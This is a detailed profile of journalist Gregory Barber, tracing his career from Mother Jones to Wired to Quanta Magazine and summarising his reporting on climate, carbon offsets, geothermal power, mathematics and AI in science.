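# Gregory Barber: his career as a Wired staff writer and his journalism since

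## Who is Gregory Barber, and what did he cover at Wired?

Gregory Barber is an American journalist in San Francisco who writes about mathematics, science, energy and the environment. He was a staff writer at the technology magazine Wired and is now a contributing writer at Quanta Magazine, which covers mathematics and basic science. Quanta's *Gregory Barber* page lists him under that title, with articles dated up to September 2026. On his Bluesky profile, Barber also mentions his work in the New York Times and MIT Technology Review and says he teaches at the University of California, Berkeley.

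The sources for Barber's years at Wired are other outlets' author pages, his own posts and works that cite him, not Wired's own pages. The most useful sources for his career as a whole are the staff list in Mother Jones' *January/February 2016 Issue* (2016), his dated posts on Bluesky, and the author pages at Grist, an American climate news site (*Articles by Gregory Barber*), and National Observer, a Canadian one (*Gregory Barber*).

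| Date | Post or event | Standing of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Bachelor's degree at Columbia University | No source gives a year |
| January/February 2016 | Fellow at Mother Jones | Documented |
| Later in 2016, probably | Senior editorial fellow at Mother Jones | Title documented, date inferred |
| June 2019 | Writing for Wired | Documented |
| About 2022 to early 2023 | Staff writer at Wired on energy and the environment | Post documented, dates inferred |
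| November 2023 | Last new Wired story that he posts on Bluesky | Documented |
| Between November 2023 and April 2024 | Departure from Wired | Inferred |
| April 2024 onward | Articles for other publications | Documented |

### Columbia and Mother Jones

Barber has a degree in computer science and English literature, according to National Observer. His earliest documented position in journalism is the fellowship at Mother Jones, a nonprofit magazine based in San Francisco. The magazine's publisher runs a fellowship program named after the journalist Ben Bagdikian, and the fellows on the staff list presumably belonged to it.

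Barber probably started as a fellow at Mother Jones in the second half of 2015. The magazine's January/February 2016 issue lists him as one of four head-office fellows, but *July/August 2015 Issue* (2015) does not include him among them. He is unlikely to have started in early 2016, because magazines go to press some weeks before the cover date.

Grist's author note lists him as a "senior editorial fellow", a rank above the one he held in that winter issue. According to the two staff lists, three of the five head-office fellows in the summer of 2015 (Eddie Rios, Bryan Schatz and Luke Whelan) were senior fellows half a year later. If Barber was promoted in the same way, he became a senior fellow during 2016. No source gives the date he left or identifies an article he wrote for the magazine.

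### Why the author notes disagree

The author's note on Grist still lists Barber as a fellow at Mother Jones, but it is out of date. Directly below it is a story about air travel that he wrote for Wired. News sites tend to write an author's note once, when they first publish someone, and then reuse it. Grist probably wrote this one when it ran something from Barber's time at Mother Jones.

National Observer's note is also out of date, as it still lists him as a staff writer at Wired. Such notes are decent evidence that someone held a job but poor evidence of when, so the staff lists and dated posts matter more for the chronology.

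Wired writers' stories reach these sites through Climate Desk, a collaboration in which news outlets republish one another's climate stories and occasionally report one together. Mother Jones, where Barber worked before Wired, convened it in 2009 and still coordinates it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2010), seven outlets launched it publicly in April 2010: The Atlantic, the Center for Investigative Reporting, Grist, Mother Jones, Slate, Wired and the public television program Need to Know. Climate Desk's *About Us* page now lists 15 partners, including National Observer.

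### The energy and environment beat

According to the Canadian site National Observer, Barber covered energy and the environment at Wired. The site lists eight of his stories. Grist also ran one of them, about air travel, and credited Wired as the original publisher. The other seven very likely came from Wired in the same way.

Two of the eight stories are about materials needed to move away from fossil fuels. For one, Barber reported on attempts to re-engineer aluminum so that it could replace some of the copper that electric vehicles and renewable energy need in large amounts. Aluminum conducts electricity less well than copper. The other story is about cathodes, the positive electrodes of batteries. Many cathodes for electric vehicles contain cobalt, which is hard to source, and Chinese companies dominate cathode manufacturing. Barber reported on American firms that were entering the business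 to reduce dependence on both cobalt and Chinese manufacturers.

Another pair of stories is about how climate change affects plants. Plants lose some of their ability to fight off pathogens in hot weather, for reasons that had puzzled biologists, and Barber wrote about a possible way to restore it. The wetlands story follows a long-term study of a marsh. A marsh survives sea level rise only if it builds up soil as fast as the water rises. Carbon dioxide feeds plant growth, so researchers wanted to know whether more of it in the air would help the marsh keep pace. The extra carbon dioxide did not help enough, which National Observer summarized as "The plants aren't keeping up."

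The story on corporate emissions is about financial regulation. Large companies announce climate targets but do not always publish the figures behind them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, wanted to make them disclose their emissions to protect investors. It proposed its rule in March 2022, and the headline's wording, that companies "may soon" have to report, fits the months after the proposal.

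Barber also described how Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, was undoing years of environmental progress, and how other countries could help Ukraine rebuild its energy systems and damaged land in a greener way. Another piece covers the force of the Hunga Tonga eruption and the difficulty of monitoring hundreds of other undersea volcanoes. It describes the January 2022 eruption "one year later", so it dates from about January 2023. The piece is more about geology than climate, which shows how broadly Barber or his editors interpreted the word "environment".

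National Observer lists the stories without dates, but the Tonga piece comes first and the one on corporate emissions second to last. If the page runs from newest to oldest, as such pages usually do, most of the eight appeared between the spring of 2022 and early 2023. The list includes only stories that one partner in a climate collaboration chose to republish, so it would leave out anything he wrote on other subjects.

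Still, Barber's eight stories cover a striking range for one reporter. Climate Desk says it exists partly because newsrooms split climate coverage among separate science, technology, politics and business teams. His stories would have been divided among all four.

### Aviation and the limits of carbon offsets

The remaining story on the list is about air travel and the problem of accounting for carbon offsets. A carbon offset is a payment for cutting or absorbing emissions elsewhere, which the buyer counts against its own. For example, an airline that emits a tonne of carbon dioxide might pay for trees that will absorb a tonne, then report that the two cancel out.

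Airlines rely on offsets because they have no easy substitute for their fuel. Most big airplanes burn a kerosene-based fuel called Jet A-1. Barber writes in the version on Grist that it holds at least 60 times as much energy per unit of weight as the lithium-ion batteries in electric cars, which matters because airplanes must limit their weight. So the industry has kept burning kerosene and promised to make up for the damage by planting trees, restoring wetlands or paying people to preserve ecosystems that would otherwise disappear.

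But carbon dioxide is only part of a plane's exhaust, which also contains sulfur, nitrogen oxides, soot and water vapor. In the cold air at 35,000 feet, moisture gathers around some of the particles and freezes, leaving white trails. These can spread into thin, high clouds, which on balance trap more heat than they reflect. The nitrogen oxides help form ozone, another greenhouse gas. Barber cites a growing body of research that finds most of the warming from flying comes from effects other than carbon dioxide.

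If most of a flight's warming has causes other than carbon dioxide, more than half of the warming remains even after the airline has offset every tonne of carbon dioxide. Newly planted trees take up carbon dioxide, but they have no effect on a cloud of ice crystals over the Atlantic. This objection is separate from the more familiar complaint that offset projects absorb less than their sellers promise, and it would hold even if every project delivered in full.

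The size of *c* depends on the period being considered. The trails vanish within hours or days, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so carbon dioxide counts for more in a calculation that looks a hundred years ahead than in one that considers the warming aviation causes today. Scientists are also less sure about the effect of the clouds than about that of the gas. The word "most" refers to the shorter period. The more modest claim in National Observer's headline, that offsets alone will not make flying climate-friendly, holds over either period.

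### Fires at grid batteries

Barber kept thinking about one Wired story, which is not on National Observer's list, after he left the magazine. "Big Batteries Are Booming. So Are Fears They'll Catch Fire" is about the large battery installations that store electricity for the grid, such as solar power for use after dark. The world needs thousands more of them to limit climate change. They rarely catch fire, but many people do not want one next door, and their fears can stop a project.

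In January 2025 another fire broke out at the battery plant in Moss Landing, on the California coast south of San Francisco. Barber posted a link to the old story on January 20 with a short update. He wrote that grid battery fires were rare and becoming rarer, but that the science of putting them out was "not great" and there was very little public data on the heavy metals and toxic hydrogen fluoride gas they release. The low odds of a fire don't resolve the uncertainty about its consequences, particularly for people who live downwind.

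### When he joined and left Wired

No source gives the date on which Barber joined Wired. He was writing for the magazine by June 18, 2019, when he and Steven Levy published a story on Libra, a digital currency that Facebook announced that day. No job is on record for him in the roughly three years between his Mother Jones fellowship and that story.

No source names a beat he held before energy and the environment. The Libra story shows that he covered technology companies at some point, and he also reported on AI for Wired, which would fit his computer science degree. These few stories don't establish that he was assigned to either subject, and he may have moved between subjects without a formal change of beat.

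Barber most likely left Wired between late November 2023 and April 2024. On November 28, 2023, he posted a new Wired story about a geothermal plant in Nevada that helps power Google's data centers. The next new article of his own that he posted, in April 2024, ran in the energy publication Heatmap. He could have left some months earlier or later, since staff writers sometimes publish elsewhere and former ones sometimes write for their old magazine.

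## What has he done since leaving Wired?

Barber lost his job at Wired in a round of layoffs, according to Chris Roush's *Wired staff writer Barber departs*, a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News. He had been at the magazine since 2019. He now appears to work independently, and has written for Quanta and at least three other publications since he left. He says on his Bluesky profile that he teaches at Berkeley, but he doesn't name a department or course, and there is no other evidence that he teaches there.

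In April 2024 the energy publication Heatmap ran Barber's article on why Hawaii, a chain of volcanic islands, uses so little geothermal power. He found that state officials were asking the same question. The state has promised to get all its energy from clean sources by 2045, but in 2023 it still burned petroleum for as much as 80 percent of its electricity. In August 2024 he wrote in The New York Times Magazine about baseball on the radio and what it taught him about his grandmother.

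### Apple's eucalyptus trees

His most ambitious documented project since Wired is an investigation that MIT Technology Review published on April 24, 2025. Apple had announced a "carbon neutral" watch in the fall of 2023, and Barber became interested in the role of eucalyptus in that claim. The Fund for Investigative Journalism supported his trip to the plantations in southwestern Brazil and summarized the story in *Grantee examines controversial tree farms powering Apple's carbon neutral goal*.

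Apple wants its whole business to be carbon neutral by 2030 and plans to get there by cutting emissions 75 percent from their 2015 level and balancing the rest with carbon credits. Barber (2025) reports in *Inside the controversial tree farms powering Apple's carbon neutral goal* that the company offset 700,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2024 and will need to offset 9.6 million in 2030, almost 14 times as much. His article treats the 75 percent cut as one Apple claimed to have already made, but Apple (2025) gives 75 percent as the target and puts the cut so far at just over 60 percent. If 9.6 million tons is the last quarter of the 2015 total, Apple would have to remove about 15 million tons a year if it stopped at 60 percent. In April 2026, the company still held to the 2030 goal (Apple, 2026).

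Companies used to rely on credits for avoided emissions, which represent the carbon that stays in a forest when a landowner promises not to clear it. But it is hard to prove that anyone would have cleared that forest, and the clearing may move elsewhere. Apple has therefore turned to credits for removal, which represent carbon that newly planted trees take out of the air.

A eucalyptus tree is roughly 47 percent carbon, and Brazilian growers can harvest one for pulp after about seven years. A plantation can earn carbon credits even if its trees will become toilet paper, because the credits depend on the average amount of carbon it holds over many harvests. Suppose a hectare of trees builds up 100 tons of carbon, loggers cut it, and the cycle starts again. Over the decades, the hectare holds about 50 tons on average. If the pasture before it held 5 tons, the gain is 45. The project can earn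 credits while the long-term average is rising. After that, someone has to keep replanting for as long as the carbon is supposed to stay out of the air.

Apple invests through its Restore Fund, a $200 million partnership with Goldman Sachs and the environmental nonprofit Conservation International. The largest of the fund's first three investments was in Brazilian timber managed by BTG Pactual, Latin America's biggest investment bank. The bank's timber subsidiary planned a $1 billion program, half eucalyptus and half native vegetation, on old cattle pasture. By the time of Barber's article, it had raised $630 million and earmarked 270,000 hectares, more than twice the area of Los Angeles. Microsoft had agreed to buy credits for 8 million tons of carbon dioxide from the first farm, Project Alpha, then the largest such purchase ever.

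BTG at first kept the location of Project Alpha confidential. Barber searched municipal land records for a recently sold ranch of 24,000 hectares and found one called Fazenda Engano, or "Deception Farm". The bank later showed him around. About a quarter of the ranch had kept its native vegetation when the rest became pasture in the 1980s, and BTG planned to restore another 13 percent, for a total of 37 percent. Brazilian law already requires landowners in the region to preserve between 20 and 35 percent. BTG's overall target is half, which it says it will reach by protecting more land on later farms. In August 2026 BTG Pactual TIG (2026), the timber subsidiary, announced that restoration was under way on more than 20,000 hectares, equal to about 15 percent of half the earmarked land.

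The ecologists object mainly because the region, the Cerrado, is a savanna. It has 12,000 species of flowering plants, 4,000 of which grow nowhere else, and farmers and ranchers have cleared about half of it since the 1970s. Much of its plant life is underground, and it needs sunlight and regular fires. Giselda Durigan, an ecologist in São Paulo, told Barber that abandoned pasture can begin to recover by itself, but native plants struggle to return after eucalyptus. Lucy Rowland of the University of Exeter said no eucalyptus planting in the Cerrado should ever earn carbon credits. The two sides also disagree about what used to grow at Project Alpha. A land survey from the 1980s classified it as typical Cerrado, mostly shrubs with some trees, but BTG says the survey was wrong and that satellite images show a closed forest.

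Residents complained mostly about water. One retired couple had given up their vegetable garden to save their well, and the streams nearby were dry. After Barber's visit, a study attributed the depletion of 350 springs in the area to eucalyptus, and the state opened an inquiry. But the evidence is mixed, since eucalyptus uses four times as much water as native plants in some parts of the Cerrado and about the same amount in others. Marine Dubos-Raoul, a geographer who organized a petition against the industry, admitted that the local evidence was more anecdotal than statistical. The complaints were about the older plantations around the pulp mills, not Project Alpha, where the trees were at most a couple of years old. But one man whose family runs a river resort was grateful to the pulp company Suzano for bringing his town to life.

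In the article, Chris Busch, Apple's director of environmental initiatives, replied in general terms that cutting emissions comes first and that the fund aims for measurable carbon benefits along with financial returns. Mark Wishnie of BTG answered the ecologists more directly, saying that the government had analyzed the watershed and that the land could support the trees. He also argued that nobody would restore so much of the Cerrado without the income from timber. Conservation International, which advises on the project, makes a similar case in *In Brazil's Cerrado, a billion-dollar bet pays off*, where its scientist Will Turner warns against a "snap judgment" on non-native trees.

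Even if BTG is right about the water and the wildlife, the credits offset emissions only if nobody would have planted the trees anyway. BTG argues that an ordinary timber company would not have come because the farm is far from existing pulp mills. But Barber learned that a new highway would soon link the area to the pulp region, and a local official expected tens of thousands of hectares of eucalyptus there within a few years. If the official is right, much of the carbon might have been stored without Apple. Barbara Haya, who studies offsets at Berkeley, suggested to him that companies could pay for conservation without claiming that it cancels an exact quantity of emissions. That would avoid the problem, but companies would have to stop using the term "carbon neutral".

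A German court has since ruled that Apple can no longer market the watch as "CO2 neutral". On September 3, 2025, Barber reposted the news from someone who recommended his article as background. Nothing suggests that the article influenced the court. It is also mainly about Project Alpha's trees, not those behind the credits that Apple bought for the watch. Those credits came partly from a eucalyptus plantation in Paraguay, according to Climate Tracker's *The Pesticide-Contaminated Carbon Credits Apple Is Buying in Paraguay* (2025), and Project Alpha had not yet submitted its carbon plans for certification when Barber's article came out.

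The investigation made Barber a finalist for a 2026 Livingston Award, a prize for journalists under 35. Wallace House's *Announcing the 2026 Livingston Awards Finalists* (2026) lists it among 14 entries in international reporting. Wallace House's *Announcing the 2026 Livingston Award Winners* (2026) shows that the award went to three journalists who had worked with ProPublica and The Texas Tribune.

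### Shapes and spheres

Most of Barber's other documented work since Wired is about mathematics. His first article on Quanta Magazine's list, from June 2024, is about the worst shape for packing a flat surface. Squares can cover a surface completely, but circles cover at most 90.69 percent of it. Karl Reinhardt made a guess about the worst shape in 1934, and the University of Pittsburgh's *The Reinhardt Conjecture about Bad Packings* (2017) still described the problem as unresolved. Among shapes that have no dents and look the same after a half turn, the leading candidate is an octagon with rounded corners, which covers at most 90.24 percent, according to *A Packing Pessimization Problem* (2014). Barber reported on two mathematicians who had proved a related conjecture, a step toward settling the question.

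In September 2024 he wrote *Mathematicians Discover New Shapes to Solve Decades-Old Geometry Problem* for Quanta Magazine, about shapes that are equally wide in every direction. The circle is one, and the Reuleaux triangle, which has bulging sides, is another with a smaller area than a circle of the same width. In 1988 the mathematician Oded Schramm asked whether constant-width shapes in higher dimensions could be much smaller than a ball of the same width. A team found a simple way to build such shapes, a result also covered in Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Are Excited About a Newly Discovered Shape*.

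His next article, *Mathematicians Discover New Way for Spheres to 'Kiss'* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), is about how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. On a table, six pennies fit exactly around a seventh. In three dimensions, twelve balls fit around one, with some space left over. Isaac Newton and the astronomer David Gregory supposedly disagreed in 1694 about whether a thirteenth would fit. Newton thought it wouldn't, and mathematicians proved him right in 1952.

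The question makes sense in any number of dimensions. Two numbers give the position of a point on a table and three give it in a room, so a point in 19 dimensions is a list of 19 numbers. Mathematicians know the exact answer only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In other dimensions they have a lower bound, which is the size of the largest arrangement anyone has found, and an upper bound, which they have proved no arrangement can exceed.

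The answer in 24 dimensions, 196,560, comes from the Leech lattice, a highly symmetrical grid of points that John Leech constructed in 1967. The best known arrangements in dimensions 17 to 21 were slices of this grid, and nobody improved on them for more than half a century. In 2022 Anqi Li, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up the problem for a class project. Her professor, Henry Cohn, promised she could still get an A if nothing worked.

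Li's idea was to change some signs. In 19 dimensions, most of the positions in the old arrangement are lists with eight entries of 1 or −1 and zeros everywhere else, and the number of minus signs is always even. Li made it odd, and these spheres still don't overlap. The test for overlap is to multiply two spheres' lists entry by entry and add up the results. *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024) uses a scale on which the spheres fit if the total is 4 or less. Two lists with their nonzero entries in the same eight places must differ in at least two signs, whether the number of minus signs is even in both or odd in both, so the total is at most 6 − 2 = 4. Lists with nonzero entries in different places share at most four of those places, so those spheres fit too.

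It also makes room for more spheres. For example, a new sphere might have 19 entries that are all about 0.65. In the even arrangement, some of the existing lists have eight 1s and no minus signs, so the total is 8 × 0.65, or about 5.2, and the spheres overlap. In the odd arrangement, each of these lists has at least one minus sign, so the total is at most 7 × 0.65 − 0.65, or about 3.9, and the new sphere fits. Cohn and Li fitted in 1,024 such spheres by changing the signs of the entries according to an error-correcting code, which is a set of patterns that all differ from one another in several places. They needed a more elaborate construction in dimensions 17 and 18.

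| Dimension | Leech, 1967 | Cohn and Li | Spheres added | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5,346 | 5,730 | 384 | 10,978 |
| 18 | 7,398 | 7,654 | 256 | 16,406 |
| 19 | 10,668 | 11,692 | 1,024 | 24,417 |
| 20 | 17,400 | 19,448 | 2,048 | 36,195 |
| 21 | 27,720 | 29,768 | 2,048 | 53,524 |

The gains are small compared with the distance to the upper bounds, and the method failed in dimensions 22 and 23. Mathematicians were more interested in the fact that the new arrangements are less symmetrical than slices of the Leech lattice. Cohn told Barber that progress had stopped because researchers were stuck, not because they were close to the truth. Barber writes that it is unclear why changing the signs creates enough space. The calculation above shows that the new spheres fit, but it doesn't give a deeper reason. Ho (2026), in *A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions*,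 has since raised the 19-dimensional record to 11,948. Ho kept Cohn and Li's basic arrangement but chose a less regular code, which has room for 1,280 extra spheres instead of 1,024.

### Infinity, maps and tipping points

Barber's next pieces for Quanta were about the foundations of mathematics, apart from one article about AI in science and another about climate tipping points. In June 2025 he wrote about two new notions of infinity that challenge a long-standing plan to define the mathematical universe. Two more articles followed on April 29, 2026. One is about ultrafinitism, a philosophy that rejects the infinite altogether. Most mathematicians have dismissed it as heresy, but according to Quanta it is now producing new insights. The other is about the "final axiom" of set theory, the system of basic assumptions on which modern mathematics rests. That axiom is presumably the axiom of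 choice, which lets mathematicians pick one item from each of infinitely many collections without giving a rule for picking.

In September 2026 Quanta Magazine published his article *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*. The theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. The article describes how Alfred Kempe turned each region into a point in 1879 and joined neighbors with lines. Every such network contains at least one pattern from a certain list. The theorem is true if, for every pattern on the list, you can remove it, color the rest and put it back without needing a fifth color. Kempe used a list of six patterns, but 11 years later Percy Heawood found that Kempe's argument failed for one of them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken succeeded with 1,482 patterns and a computer, to the dismay of many colleagues. A team reduced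 the list to 633 in 1997.

The new proof uses 8,202 patterns, so it is hardly simpler, but its method is faster. The 1997 method removes patterns one at a time, and the number of steps grows with the square of the number of regions. The six researchers looked for patterns in parts of the network neglected in earlier proofs, where every point has exactly six neighbors. They found enough to remove many at once without interference. For a map with a million regions, that cuts the work from about a trillion steps to roughly 20 million, ignoring constant factors. Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, told Barber that he would still like a proof that needs no computer.

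Barber combined his two main subjects in "The Math of Catastrophe", which he wrote in September 2025 for a Quanta series on climate science. The article is about whether mathematicians can make predictions of climate tipping points useful. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate, such as an ice sheet, changes drastically and may not recover even if temperatures fall again. In its summary of the article, Quanta describes the predictions as "both wildly dramatic and wildly uncertain", and a government can do little planning based on a warning that an ice sheet will collapse at some unknown temperature.

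## How much of his work concerns AI and data centers?

AI is a minor subject in Barber's known work. Two of his Wired stories from 2019 and one of his nine known articles for Quanta Magazine are about it. His last known new story for Wired is about a power plant that helps supply Google's data centers. He may well have written more about AI at Wired, but no source describes it as his beat.

### AI stories at Wired

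"Some US Cities Are Moving Into Real-Time Facial Surveillance," published on May 17, 2019, is Barber's earliest known story for Wired. It came out a month before his story on Libra.

Police often use facial recognition on still photos, for example to compare a suspect's picture with a database of mugshots. Real-time surveillance goes further by checking the faces of people in live video as they walk past a camera. Detroit signed a three-year, $1 million contract for such software in 2017. The software could draw on a network of more than 500 cameras, at places such as gas stations, churches, health clinics and, from 2018, schools. San Francisco, where Barber lives, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in the same month as his story. A year later, Detroit's police chief said the software alone would fail to solve a case at least 95 percent of the time.

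In September 2019 Barber wrote *Artificial Intelligence Confronts a 'Reproducibility' Crisis*, about whether another team can follow the published method of an AI study and get the same result. According to the article's summary, quoted in a mailing-list post by De Martin (2019), even the researchers who build machine-learning systems can't see how they work, so outsiders struggle to assess the results.

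Money was another obstacle. *Are Those Results Reproducible?*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's short summary of the Wired story, explains that better-funded labs tended to get better results, which poorer labs often couldn't afford to repeat. Some researchers wanted their colleagues to report the hardware, software and computing power behind each result. For its December 2019 meeting, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked authors to submit their papers with a reproducibility checklist introduced by Joëlle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University and Facebook. A checklist tells other labs what they would need to repeat a result, even if they can't afford it.

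### A geothermal plant and Google's data centers

Barber's Wired story of November 28, 2023 is about Project Red, a pilot plant in northern Nevada that the startup Fervo Energy developed with Google. The plant uses enhanced geothermal energy, which generates electricity from underground heat in places where older methods don't work.

A conventional geothermal plant needs hot rock, underground water, and enough natural cracks for the water to move through. Few places have all three. Most of the heat within reach of a drill is in dry, solid rock, so engineers have to supply the water and open the cracks.

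Fervo drilled two wells thousands of feet down and then horizontally through the hot rock for 3,250 feet. The drilling techniques and the next step, fracturing the rock, both come from the oil and gas industry. Cold water goes down one well, picks up heat as it flows through the fractures, and comes back up the other. At the surface, its heat drives a generator. Google's *A first-of-its-kind geothermal project is now operational* adds that Fervo installed fiber-optic cables that measure the flow and temperature in real time.

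In a 30-day test, the system produced a flow of 63 liters per second and reached 191°C, according to the American Public Power Association. That was enough for 3.5 megawatts of electricity. Engineers had been pumping water through hot rock for decades, but this flow was more than double the previous record, according to the petroleum engineering magazine JPT. A plant's output depends on both the flow rate and the temperature of the water.

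Even so, 3.5 megawatts is very little compared with what data centers use. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) reports that the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. A 3.5-megawatt plant running nonstop for a year would generate about 0.03 terawatt-hours, so it would take roughly 16,000 of them to supply that much.

Fervo sends the electricity through the existing Blue Mountain geothermal plant to the utility NV Energy rather than directly to Google, as Maria Gallucci reported for Canary Media, and Google's data centers draw on the same grid. Google wanted this kind of power because it had promised to run on carbon-free energy around the clock by 2030. Solar and wind can't do that alone, and data centers have some of the strictest reliability requirements of any customer, according to an expert quoted in Scientific American's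 *Google Taps Hot Rocks to Cool Climate*.

When Barber posted the story, he called the pilot "a preamble to bigger plans", and some of those plans have since been carried out. In June 2024 Fervo signed a 115-megawatt agreement with Google and NV Energy, according to JPT. On September 30, 2026, the first plant at Fervo's much larger site in Utah began commercial operation with a net output of 33 megawatts, more than nine times the pilot's (Fervo announced it the next day).

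The story fits better with Barber's energy reporting than with his work on AI. Data centers matter in it because their owners can afford an unproven technology. Google did not mention AI in its announcement.

### AI that suggests what to study

Barber's one long article on AI is *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, published in Quanta Magazine on April 30, 2025. It is about using AI to propose experiments, hypotheses or research topics. This is more ambitious than processing data, which scientists have done with machine learning for years, or searching the literature and fixing code, which many now do with chatbots.

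It begins with Mario Krenn, who in 2014 was a doctoral student in quantum physics at the University of Vienna. His group wanted to observe a particular quantum state, but after months at the blackboard they still hadn't found the right arrangement of lenses, crystals and mirrors for a laser beam. Krenn had read about an IBM system that invented recipes. The IBM researchers argued that creativity is measurable, which meant that a computer could try to maximize it. So Krenn wrote a program called Melvin, which combined laboratory equipment as if it were ingredients. He left it running overnight, and by morning it had produced a design.

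The experiment worked, though it took another four years. Krenn's adviser, Anton Zeilinger, who later won a Nobel Prize, noticed that the design was asymmetric while the state they wanted was symmetric, and suggested that some bias had made the group miss it. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment with Krenn, thought Melvin had saved time but hadn't shown much creative insight, since the group could have found the design without it, though he acknowledged to Barber that they hadn't.

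Google's "AI co-scientist", announced in early 2025, takes a question from a scientist and uses several AI agents to propose, debate, rank and refine answers. Before the announcement, Google asked two microbiologists at Imperial College London, José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, to try it. They asked it about one way that a type of virus spreads its genetic information. They had already found the answer in their labs but hadn't published it, so the system couldn't look it up. It produced the correct answer along with a number of poor ideas.

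Costa thought that their habitual ways of thinking had kept them from an idea that was fairly obvious in retrospect. But the two scientists came to regard the system as a very powerful search engine that had combined findings already in the literature. The test was also easier than real research. Penadés and Costa supplied the question, which Penadés considers the most valuable part, and because they knew the answer, they could immediately pick it out from the bad ideas. Other scientists would have had to test the candidates in the lab.

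So neither Melvin nor the co-scientist chose what to investigate. Krenn came closer to that with a later project, after he founded what he calls the Artificial Scientist Lab at a Max Planck institute in Germany. He trained an AI on millions of research papers and had it suggest ideas and collaborators to individual scientists. More than 100 of them rated the suggestions from 1 to 5. Most got a 1, but about a quarter got a 4 or 5, for interesting or very interesting.

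Krenn was pleased with a quarter, and doubted that he could come up with so many interesting ideas himself. It is hard to know whether he is right, because the article gives no ratings for ideas from human colleagues. The survey measured only interest, and an interesting idea may still be wrong or impossible to test. Krenn finds it hard to see how such programs could produce anything like Einstein's theory of gravity. But he points out that nobody fully understands how people do it either, and he is optimistic that a machine could be built to do it.

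### Why other scientists object

Ana Bastos, an Earth systems scientist at Leipzig University, refused to take part in Krenn's survey. She told him she didn't see how a faster supply of ideas would solve any of science's problems, and that she expected it to make research "less disruptive, less human and less diverse".

Bastos uses machine learning in her own work but objects to exaggerated hopes for it. A colleague had predicted that AI would solve climate modeling within five years and that physics could then be discarded. AI weather forecasts beat traditional ones at some tasks, but Bastos says they tend to underestimate the most extreme events. They also learn from patterns in past weather, which may not hold as the climate changes. They work best over short periods with plenty of data, conditions that long-term climate modeling lacks.

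She had also noticed that work using AI gets grants and journal publications more easily, and wondered what research was going unfunded and unpublished as a result. If she is right, scientists may choose AI to get funded and published, even where another method would suit the question better. She had seen people rely on AI literature reviews without checking the citations, and feared that AI might one day judge papers and grant applications. These are one scientist's observations, and the article has no figures on how funders or journals treat AI research.

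Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at Berkeley who applies AI to biology, is more enthusiastic. She compares AI to the microscope and the internet, and sees speed as one of its great benefits. But she thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold succeeded because it could learn from decades of carefully labeled experimental results, which cost about $20 billion to produce, and most fields have no comparable data.

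Some researchers hope to get around the shortage by training AI on data that other AI systems have generated, or by relying on a language model's general knowledge. Listgarten expects both to disappoint. In the title of an article for Nature Biotechnology, she likened AI-generated data to a perpetual motion machine. She argues that somebody still has to run experiments in the lab. Her argument is strongest for sciences that depend on experiments and weaker for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without new data.

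AlphaFold is also the article's best example of scientists adapting to AI. Philip Romero, a protein engineer at Duke University, recalled that people used to scoff at AI tools in his field because the tools seemed to skip the work of understanding what a protein does. AlphaFold then effectively solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape, but the shape didn't directly explain its function. Romero's colleagues still had harder questions to work on, and they could get to them sooner. "I think satisfaction is way up," he said.

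### The study that MIT disowned

Barber contrasted Romero's experience with a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the study, a company had given more than 1,000 of its researchers an AI tool that suggested new materials. The company supposedly introduced the tool in waves, which let Toner-Rodgers compare researchers who had it with those still waiting for it.

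| Reported effect of the AI tool | Figure |
|---|---|
| New materials discovered | 44% more |
| Patents obtained | 39% more |
| New products created | 17% more |
| Output of the top tenth of scientists | 81% more |
| Users whose job satisfaction fell | Over 80% |

The study attributed the last figure to the AI taking over the most creative part of the job. The best scientists supposedly gained the most because they could tell which of its suggestions to ignore.

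On May 16, 2025, just over two weeks after Barber's article came out, MIT said after an internal review that it "has no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. Quanta Magazine left the article's text unchanged but added an editor's note and marked the six passages that refer to the study with asterisks.

Barber couldn't have known what the review would find, but he presented the figures as established and didn't mention that the study was a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. He also didn't name the company, so readers couldn't check the story with it, although he had written in 2019 about results that outsiders struggle to verify.

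Losing the study seriously weakens one part of the article. The study was the article's only controlled comparison, its only numerical evidence that AI makes scientists more productive, and its only evidence that AI makes large numbers of them unhappy. Listgarten had suggested to Barber that the company's researchers were miserable because they had lost their autonomy and felt like the machine's assistants. That may be true of some workplaces, but in the article it explains a finding that nobody has reason to believe. MIT's statement doesn't show that the opposite is true, so without the study the article has no good evidence either way about AI's effect on a large research staff.

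The rest of it doesn't depend on Toner-Rodgers. Melvin's design still worked, the co-scientist still found the right hypothesis, and the objections from Bastos and Listgarten rest on other grounds. The remaining handful of cases and one survey are enough to show that AI can sometimes suggest a good idea, but not how often it will.

### Later evidence and Barber's own views

The article describes generative AI as weak at reasoning and prone to struggle with basic math, which is no longer true. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, 2026). But people had posed that problem long before, and AI is still much less reliable at judging what is worth studying. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick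 the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. AI agents also have difficulty carrying out a study once they have the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results.

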